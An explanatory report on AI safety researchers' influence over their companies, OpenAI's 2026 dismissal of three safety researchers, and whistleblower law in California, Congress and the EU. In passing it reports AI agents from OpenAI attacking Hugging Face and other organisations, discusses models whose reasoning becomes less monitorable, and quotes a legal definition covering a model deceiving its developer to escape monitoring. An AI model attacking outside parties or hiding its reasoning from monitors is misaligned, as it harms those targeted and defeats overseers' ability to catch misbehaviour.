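AI companies compete for the few people who know how to build and test the most capable models, and those people can change employers easily. In June 2025 Meta hired at least eight researchers from OpenAI. Chen wrote to his staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something", and that OpenAI was reconsidering its pay. The Hans India's *OpenAI Recalibrates to Retain Talent Amid Meta’s AI Hiring Spree* also reports Altman's claim that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer called the claim misleading, and three of the researchers who moved said the figure was false.

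The episode is good evidence that companies fear losing researchers, but OpenAI responded with money. Researchers would find it harder to use the same fear to make a company more cautious. If losing a researcher costs a company $10 million in recruitment and delays, and 20 researchers threaten to leave, the company stands to lose $200 million. It would immediately agree to drop a contract clause that it never uses to keep them. But if they want to postpone a launch and the delay would cost $2 billion, the company would do better to let them go, unless many others are likely to follow.

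The threat to resign is also weaker when an employee objects to the whole industry. An engineer who wants more pay can move to a competitor, so her old employer loses her and a rival gains her skills. Someone like Coxon, who thinks every company is racing irresponsibly, can't credibly threaten to join another one. Anthropic lost a researcher when he left, but his departure didn't help OpenAI.

Such critics can also influence a company through its recruitment. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and the audience must have included people considering a job at Anthropic. A company that attracts staff by promising to be careful has more to lose from such a warning than one that doesn't, so Anthropic should be unusually sensitive to what its own researchers say about it.

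### When companies gave way

Wiblin calls the track record of pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" given the modest effort behind it, and attributes this partly to the companies' fear of losing talent. He describes pressure from several sources, including staff, journalists and outside experts. His claim fits some cases much better than others.

OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in November 2023, but the investors and Altman himself wanted the same thing. The company dropped its threats to former employees' vested shares after the press exposed them in May 2024, but it lost little by doing so. Neither case shows that employees can make a company accept a large commercial loss for the sake of safety.

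A polite private request achieved much less. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested to Altman that the company "pivot to safety" by putting more resources into safeguards and easing its push to release new models. According to Sherry in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Kokotajlo later said that Altman claimed to agree but that very little changed. Google also kept to its decision about Timnit Gebru despite the staff petition. The signatories had not threatened to resign, and the petition did not disrupt Google's business.

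Anthropic's draft federal bill is a more mixed case. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could seek to halt the training of a dangerous model, through a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. After public criticism, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better but treated it mainly as a failure of communication. Wiblin thought the disagreement was about substance. Anthropic made some concessions, offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate "kill switches", but it did not change its position on the power to halt training.

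Wiblin also points out that Anthropic had promoted the bill privately, which made it hard for insiders to object. Scarce skills don't help safety staff influence a proposal they don't know about, so their bargaining power depends on what management tells them, and on leaks when management tells them nothing.

The most recent apparent success came on 12 September 2026, when Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, following a commitment Amodei made for Anthropic the same day. The promise came four days after Coxon's announcement and one day after Benton called for independent assessments, but it also followed a summer of attacks by OpenAI's own agents. The resignations may have added to the pressure, but nobody can separate their effect from that of a competitor's promise and a very public accident. OpenAI's dismissals the next month led the three researchers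 to question whether it would keep the promise, and the company says it will.

In these cases, companies gave in most readily when many people objected at once, the objection was public and the change cost little. On this evidence, Wiblin's advice to speak up is reasonable, since a single resignation can start a wider protest. But there is much less reason to expect that staff could stop a profitable launch.

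### The charge that alarm pays

Some critics think that people who warn of an AI catastrophe benefit from the warning. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) records the complaint that unrealistic doomsday scenarios serve the AI field. AP cites unnamed sceptics who argue that a company makes its product sound impressive by calling it dangerous. It also mentions that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned.

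Other critics have made the charge under their own names. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would protect them from competitors. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025 and called its warnings fear-mongering. Both had interests of their own, since Meta gave away its models and feared restrictions on doing so, and Sacks was a technology investor serving an administration that opposed most AI regulation.

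Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on the paper that Google tried to stop made a different criticism in 2023, in response to an earlier letter that called for a six-month pause. They argued that talk of an AI apocalypse exaggerates what the systems can do and distracts from the harm companies are already causing. This criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested, because two of them had lost their jobs at Google after a dispute over research into such harm. It also concerns what safety staff choose to study, and staff can have an interest in that choice even if they don't care about their employer's share price.

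The critics' evidence is mainly about who benefits. Regulation can favour large companies, because a rule that costs each developer $20 million a year is a small expense for Anthropic but may close a start-up. An agreement to slow everybody down could also preserve the lead of the companies already in front. Anthropic's draft bill fits the accusation fairly well, because the company warns of catastrophe but proposed a law that would have removed most of the states' existing controls and left the federal government with a weak one.

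Alarm about AI can also bring safety staff larger teams and budgets. Researchers who predict a catastrophe get invitations and press coverage that those who predict a manageable problem do not. These incentives are real, but the critics have not produced a case in which safety staff knowingly raised a risk estimate to get a larger budget.

Coxon had already said that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound sensible in the press but express much greater fear in private. If so, the companies are understating their alarm in public, which makes marketing an unlikely motive. Outsiders can check that he gave up his shares, though not what people say in private. Kokotajlo had likewise been willing to lose millions of dollars to criticise OpenAI. Their conduct is strong evidence that they meant what they said,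 but it is little evidence about the sincerity of colleagues who give similar warnings and keep their shares.

Sincerity also does not rule out bias, since people whose work matters more as the danger grows may honestly overestimate it. The attack on Hugging Face was better evidence of danger than anyone's estimate, because an outside company had suffered it and outside investigators could study the records. It made it harder to say that safety staff had invented the problem of controlling these systems, though it did not settle whether AI will kill everyone.

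Benton's move to METR ends his dependence on an AI company but leaves him some incentive to be alarmed, because an organisation that studies catastrophic risks would find it harder to raise money if people stopped believing in those risks. The disclosures he wants would also help with this problem. If companies had to publish their accidents and near-misses, readers could compare the warnings of safety staff with what the systems had done.

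## OpenAI's dismissals of safety staff

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. They deny leaking anything, and believe the company dismissed them because they pressed it on safety and worked closely with outsiders. Korbak's job required him to talk to outside experts, so the dispute is about what the three shared, how they shared it, and whether OpenAI would have dismissed less critical employees for the same thing.

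### The three researchers and their work

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its "chain of thought", before it answers, and it is monitorable if those steps reveal misbehaviour. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve this monitorability. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. Balesni feared that companies would make models much better at thinking without writing anything down.

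In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their jobs at OpenAI. Korbak looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in models of the same class as Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni tested models for misalignment and tried to get several companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

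They also voiced their worries in public, and thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects some of their posts. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Wang that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards AI that improves itself. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

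### The leak inquiry

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid AI designs that allow longer reasoning with less of it written down. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He told the Journal that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that he gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

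METR had meanwhile hired Greenblatt to help read the records of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak was in touch with him too, through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security investigators questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the three had set their Signal chats with an outside safety researcher to delete messages automatically. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential.

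About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

### The reasons given

OpenAI has not published its reasons for dismissing each person. The table gives them as the researchers report them.

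| Researcher | Reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and contact with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
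| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

The researchers say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Korbak and Balesni say its leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but that this wasn't the only reason. She said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes it harder to tell what it objected to in her case. According to KJZZ, the company said all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI later described a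 "pattern of misconduct", again without giving details.

On 8 October the researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being The Information's source. They said a rumour about a "shared board-level memo" rested on a mistaken assumption, and that OpenAI had never raised it with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

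The letter doesn't mention Signal or the disappearing messages that investigators had found. Korbak has since defended disappearing messages as a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, which may be true.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

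### Three explanations

OpenAI's leak inquiry may have found a real breach of the company's information rules, it may have blamed the wrong people, or managers may have used it to punish dissent.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is public | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real breach | A particular piece of information, a recipient or forbidden channel, and a rule in force at the time | An unapproved app, deleted messages, and OpenAI's claim of repeated violations | The investigators' report and a dated copy of the policy |
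| Mistaken inquiry | Suspicion that began with the article and spread to Greenblatt's contacts without proof | The order of events, and denials from everyone accused | The identity of The Information's source |
| Punishment for dissent | Managers who wanted the three gone before the inquiry, or lighter treatment of others who did the same things | Earlier friction over METR's access, and the three's outspokenness | Managers' messages from before September, and records of how OpenAI treated other Signal users |

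The explanations can overlap. A manager who already finds someone difficult will probably read an ambiguous message less charitably, and may honestly believe the message was the reason for the dismissal.

Wiblin thinks the reasons were probably pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person although all three meetings took place at the same time. The differences are less suspicious than they look, because investigators who search phones and access records for one leak may well find several unrelated violations. Holding the meetings simultaneously would also stop the first person dismissed from warning the others. But if the inquiry found no leak, OpenAI still had to decide whether the lesser violations deserved dismissal, and dislike of the employees could have affected that decision.

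OpenAI's dismissal of three prominent critics at once is also weak evidence of punishment, because a leak inquiry starts with people who talk to outsiders, and those people are often outspoken. Suppose OpenAI had 200 safety staff and 40 of them were outspoken. The chance that three people picked at random would all be outspoken is under 1%. If the three were instead picked from 20 people who had regular contact with outside researchers, and 15 of those were outspoken, the chance would be about 40%. This explanation fits Wang less well than the others, since the reason she reports for her dismissal has nothing to do with outside researchers.

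OpenAI plausibly punished the three for helping outsiders see more than managers wanted. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak complained internally that METR would get too little access. In the week he lost his job, Balesni saw auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why, when Sam Altman had already promised continuing, employee-like access. thezvi quotes his account in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI probably didn't punish the three simply for their opinions about monitorability, because Pachocki had publicly said much the same thing. He called monitorability fragile and said he wanted to prevent a race into designs that nobody can monitor.

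The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All three researchers think the terms fall well short of what Altman promised, so they can still argue that the company wanted less scrutiny.

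Their argument that they had no motive to leak the story is reasonable but not conclusive. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits, and a report that a rival has gained from a less readable design does give other companies a reason to copy it. But someone equally worried about monitorability might still have leaked the story, hoping for a public outcry.

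OpenAI may be staying silent to protect the employees' privacy or the secret itself, but neither reason explains why it would refuse to tell the employees, privately and in writing, what they had done wrong. Caution about a lawsuit might explain it.

The public evidence suggests that a leak inquiry led to the dismissals and that at least one of the researchers used a channel that OpenAI says it hadn't approved. It does not show that any of them passed on a secret.

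### What could settle the dispute

Some of the evidence should be easy to find. If Wang asked to have her access removed, there should be a dated request. The email system may also show how often she opened the executive's messages. Whoever gave Balesni permission to speak to Greenblatt could say how far it went. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the company was developing them during the Hugging Face investigation. The version in force in August would show which account is right.

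The deleted Signal messages probably can't be recovered. Without them, OpenAI can't show that they contained secrets, and the researchers can't disprove it. Greenblatt could testify about them, but he is also under suspicion.

The board's Safety and Security Committee could read the investigators' report, interview the people involved, and say whether the evidence justified dismissal, without publishing secrets. A court could also compel testimony if the researchers sued, though their chances of winning would depend on what protection the law gives them.

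California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks on other organisations, rather than its dismissals of safety staff. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The case might produce evidence about how OpenAI treats employees who object, but it could succeed without such evidence.

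### Two earlier dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. The company's reported reason was that they had leaked information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). The dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked, according to Silicon UK.

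In a podcast interview two months later, Aschenbrenner said he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, this happened six months before the complaint, and the only line OpenAI objected to was about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI had itself announced a similar timetable when it gave Superalignment four years. The company also said he had been unforthcoming during the investigation. He replied that he couldn't remember everyone he had sent the document to.

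Before OpenAI dismissed him over an alleged leak, Aschenbrenner had also sent board members a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He says that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for the memo, and later told him the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

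The case resembles Balesni's. Each man says he shared a document with outside researchers after removing the secrets, and an employee who does that is at least partly deciding for himself what counts as secret. A company can reasonably want someone else to check. That would justify requiring approval, and perhaps warning anyone who didn't get it, but dismissal seems harsh if the document contained nothing sensitive.

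In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a policy executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Discrimination would justify dismissal regardless of her views on the product. The timing is only weak evidence against OpenAI, because objecting to products is part of a policy executive's job, so a dismissal for any reason would probably come soon after an objection. Outsiders have no good way to choose between the two accounts without seeing the complaint and the company's findings.

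Three such disputes in two and a half years may not show a pattern, because journalists are more likely to report the dismissal of a critic than that of someone who never complained, and they rarely write about critics who keep their jobs. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter on pacing AI development, although its request was to the US government, not to OpenAI. Korbak had openly criticised OpenAI while he worked there. The record is consistent with the claim that objecting makes employees more likely to be dismissed for other faults, but it doesn't support the claim that OpenAI dismisses everyone who objects.

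### Secrecy and outside colleagues

Safety researchers need people outside their company to find mistakes in their work and to compare results from different models. Balesni also needed other companies to join a commitment, because a competitor could adopt any powerful but unreadable design that OpenAI gave up.

But an AI developer's lead depends partly on competitors not knowing how its models work. To agree not to build a certain kind of model, companies have to describe it well enough to recognise a violation. A company that proposes such a ban may reveal to its rivals that the design works well enough to be worth banning. The rivals could learn something valuable from the negotiations and then refuse to sign. Model architecture was therefore both one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets and the subject Balesni most needed to discuss with outsiders.

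Anthropic has the same difficulty. When it gave METR staff employee-like access in October, it told its employees to share information with them, except for some categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. The contrast is sharper because OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord on independent evaluation only two days before the dismissals. But a company can promise evaluators access through an agreed channel without allowing each employee to share information independently. A hospital that admits inspectors would still object if a doctor sent them patients' records from a private account.

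The comparison works only if the agreed channel is good enough. Korbak thought METR was getting too little access. An employee in that position owes his employer confidentiality, but the company has also told the public that his work protects them. The evaluators may miss something important if he keeps to the rules, but if he decides for himself what they need, he risks revealing a secret he wrongly thought harmless.

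Clear procedures would remove much of this conflict. A company could name a person to approve or refuse requests for each kind of disclosure within two days, provide a messaging system that keeps a record, and let employees appeal refusals to the board's safety committee. Investigators could then tell whether an employee had followed the procedure or avoided it. Some disagreements would remain, because the person who approves disclosures also works for the company.

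### The two jobs of security staff

OpenAI has reason to worry about spying and theft. A few weeks before the dismissals, authorities arrested a Saudi national for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In October, OpenAI said that an employee who had returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information. The files concerned hardware, but an employee could also steal model weights, and anyone who obtained those could run the model without its safeguards.

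Security staff must sometimes investigate colleagues to protect a company's secrets. A thief and a worried researcher can look alike in the records, since both may send documents to outsiders and use encrypted apps. A team that looks for unusual contact with outsiders will keep finding safety researchers, whose jobs require such contact.

The two roles also need different kinds of trust. Investigators benefit from secrecy and surprise when they are trying to catch a thief, but they rely on employees to report ordinary mistakes. Wang says that she reported the email she had opened by accident, and that OpenAI later cited her access to that inbox as the reason for dismissing her. If her colleagues believe her, the next person who opens the wrong message has a reason to say nothing, which would make the company less secure.

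A request to unlock a personal phone is hard to refuse during a leak inquiry, because refusing looks like guilt. In its trade secrets dispute with Apple, OpenAI itself complained that Apple's case relied on unauthorised monitoring of a former employee's personal messages, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. The cases differ, since OpenAI questioned current employees and asked them openly for their phones, but both raise the same concern about private messages.

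Security investigators are also poorly placed to judge a critic of management. Management pays them, can dismiss them and acts on their report, so by most tests they have little independence from one side of the dispute. They may still be fair, and a company could make that easier to believe by having someone outside the chain of command review the evidence before it dismisses any safety researcher over a leak.

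### Whether the remaining staff are afraid

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct public evidence of a chilling effect, meaning that people keep quiet because of what happened to someone else. The evidence is weak because it comes second-hand from a person with a grievance, who doesn't say how many colleagues he heard from. Some of them may also have exaggerated their fear out of sympathy.

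In his October article, thezvi noted that no one at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals. Employees may have kept quiet out of fear, but they may also have trusted the company, or not known what had happened and thought it wiser to wait.

The reasons to expect a chilling effect are stronger than the evidence that one has occurred. After Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, ethics staff at other companies told interviewers that her case showed them the danger of objecting. OpenAI's employees were much closer to their own company's dismissals than those staff were to Gebru's, and they don't know exactly what could get them dismissed. If an employee with $2 million in unvested shares thinks that calling an outside expert carries a 1 in 200 chance of dismissal, her expected loss from the call is $10,000. She will probably skip the call if it might only slightly improve one experiment. If a clear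 rule permitted the call, she would have almost nothing to fear.

The dismissals can have this effect even if OpenAI acted in good faith. A justified dismissal can frighten innocent people if the company won't say what the offence was. OpenAI says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, but that reassures only those who already believe it.

These dismissals can't be the only cause of any reluctance found today. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2024). He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was fit to publish. He was a critic too, but he was speaking two years before the dismissals.

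The November agreements with outside evaluators will make the effect of the dismissals harder to detect. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the team from Apollo Research, one of the four evaluators, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. But employees who want to criticise their managers may not want those managers to know about the conversation. If few of them come forward, it will be unclear whether the dismissals or the new rule discouraged them.

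An anonymous survey would help. So would counts of how many concerns employees raised internally and how often they contacted outside researchers through approved channels in the three months before and after 1 October. OpenAI could collect all of this without revealing anything about its models.

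## Whistleblower law and who it covers

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Most American whistleblower law protects people who report that their employer has broken the law. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal. They also complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

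The letter asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To let them raise concerns openly with those bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
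4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, its employees should try that first. They wanted independent experts to be among the people an employee could safely tell. Neither California's law nor the federal bill that followed includes such experts.

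### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice, had named whistleblower protection as a key way to make the industry more transparent. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

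The law gives its widest protection to a "covered employee", which FindLaw's copy of the text defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm and a loss of control that injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

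A covered employee may report that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but not proof. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

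The single-incident rule excludes some very large dangers. Suppose a model is likely to help ten separate attackers, each of whom would kill 30 people. The model would contribute to 300 deaths, but no single incident would reach the threshold, so the law would not protect a warning about it as a catastrophic risk.

According to the employee provisions on FindLaw, a covered employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct it. Journalists and outside researchers are not on the list. The developer can't use a contract or policy to stop her from reporting to anyone on the list.

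Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Every month, the company must tell the person who made a report what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. At OpenAI, this gives safety staff a formal way to reach the board without going through the executives who run both research and safety. But the company still conducts the investigation, and anonymity offers little protection if only four people saw the test result described in the report.

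If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, taking into account the chilling effect on other employees. An appeal does not suspend the order. If such an order kept a researcher in her job, her shares could keep vesting, which might matter more to her than damages several years later.

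The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls meagre. OpenAI's annual revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, and at that rate it takes in $10,000 about every eight seconds. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, so enforcement depends mostly on the employee suing.

### The late amendments and the test of safety duties

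Before passing the bill, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, narrowed the definition of some safety incidents, and cut the maximum penalty for breaking the law from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments for limiting who is eligible. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to attack and evaluate models.

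An older California law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to the government or to a manager, so "illusion" is too strong. SB 53 created new legal duties, and the older law covers reports that a company has violated them. For example, an engineer with no safety duties is protected if she tells the attorney general that her company broke its published framework, hid a safety incident or made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But only employees covered by SB 53's own whistleblower provisions are protected when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

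Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had worked on pretraining. If he had wanted to warn the attorney general about a catastrophic risk while still employed, he would probably have needed to identify a broken rule, whereas a colleague on the safety team would not. The Institute for Law & AI sees some sense in this distinction, since safety staff are well placed to judge the danger. But it says the law's definition of safety staff is unclear, and could include anyone who works on information security or only the people responsible for catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, employees have to guess whether the law covers them before they speak.

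Companies also have some control over who is protected under this test, because they assign the duties. A researcher whose company moves her from testing current models to studying the long-term effects of AI might lose protection without anyone intending it. OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams often enough for this to be a practical worry.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats about warnings inside OpenAI. According to the letter, which cites the New York Times, two employees told executives months before the attack on Hugging Face that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. SB 53 would have protected these employees for reporting the danger only if they had safety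 duties and could reasonably foresee damage above the threshold, and even then the protection would not have made the executives listen.

Officials may also be unable to act on a warning. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### The federal bill

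Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Congress. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties, who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology, the kind of problem security staff find. According to the National Whistleblower Center, an "AI violation" is a breach of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

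The bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, mainly for government employees, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. An employee could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager. If her employer retaliated, she could get her job back and double her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

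AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) asks Congress to go further and protect anyone a developer has given access to a system under a written agreement, which would include many outside evaluators. It also proposes adding fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, the maximum would be $400 million, or 40,000 times California's fine.

None of this is law. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in early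 January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The November elections gave Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Grassley's party will therefore lose control of the committees, but the bill has Democratic sponsors, so it has a reasonable chance of being reintroduced. At the start of December, Congress was still arguing over what to attach to the defence bill, so the amendment might also pass before the new Congress begins.

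Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's protections. As introduced in the House in July, it would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). An engineer is protected when she reports that her company broke its framework only because SB 53 makes that illegal. If federal law removed the duty, it might remove her protection too, even if it had no provision on whistleblowers. A later version from Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, would let more protective state laws stand.

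### The European Union's rules

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach through their work. It covers contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. California's law doesn't cover relatives. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could discourage people from reporting in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

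The directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, so by itself it doesn't cover conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is the gap the *Right to Warn* signatories described. The EU's AI Act narrows the gap by making some of that conduct illegal. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the Act. A researcher who thinks her company has ignored such a risk can usually describe the problem as a breach.

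Under the EU whistleblower directive, an employee can report to her company or to the authorities, and the European AI Office has an anonymous online form. The directive also protects her if she goes public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists public statements among the reports it protects. But most staff at the leading American developers work in California, and someone with a San Francisco employment contract would probably struggle to use the EU rules against her employer.

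### Companies' own policies

In October 2024, after its exit agreements became public, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. The policy offers staff an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation for good-faith reports. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

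Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and that reports about that officer could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. That second promise went further than SB 53, which does not protect public statements.

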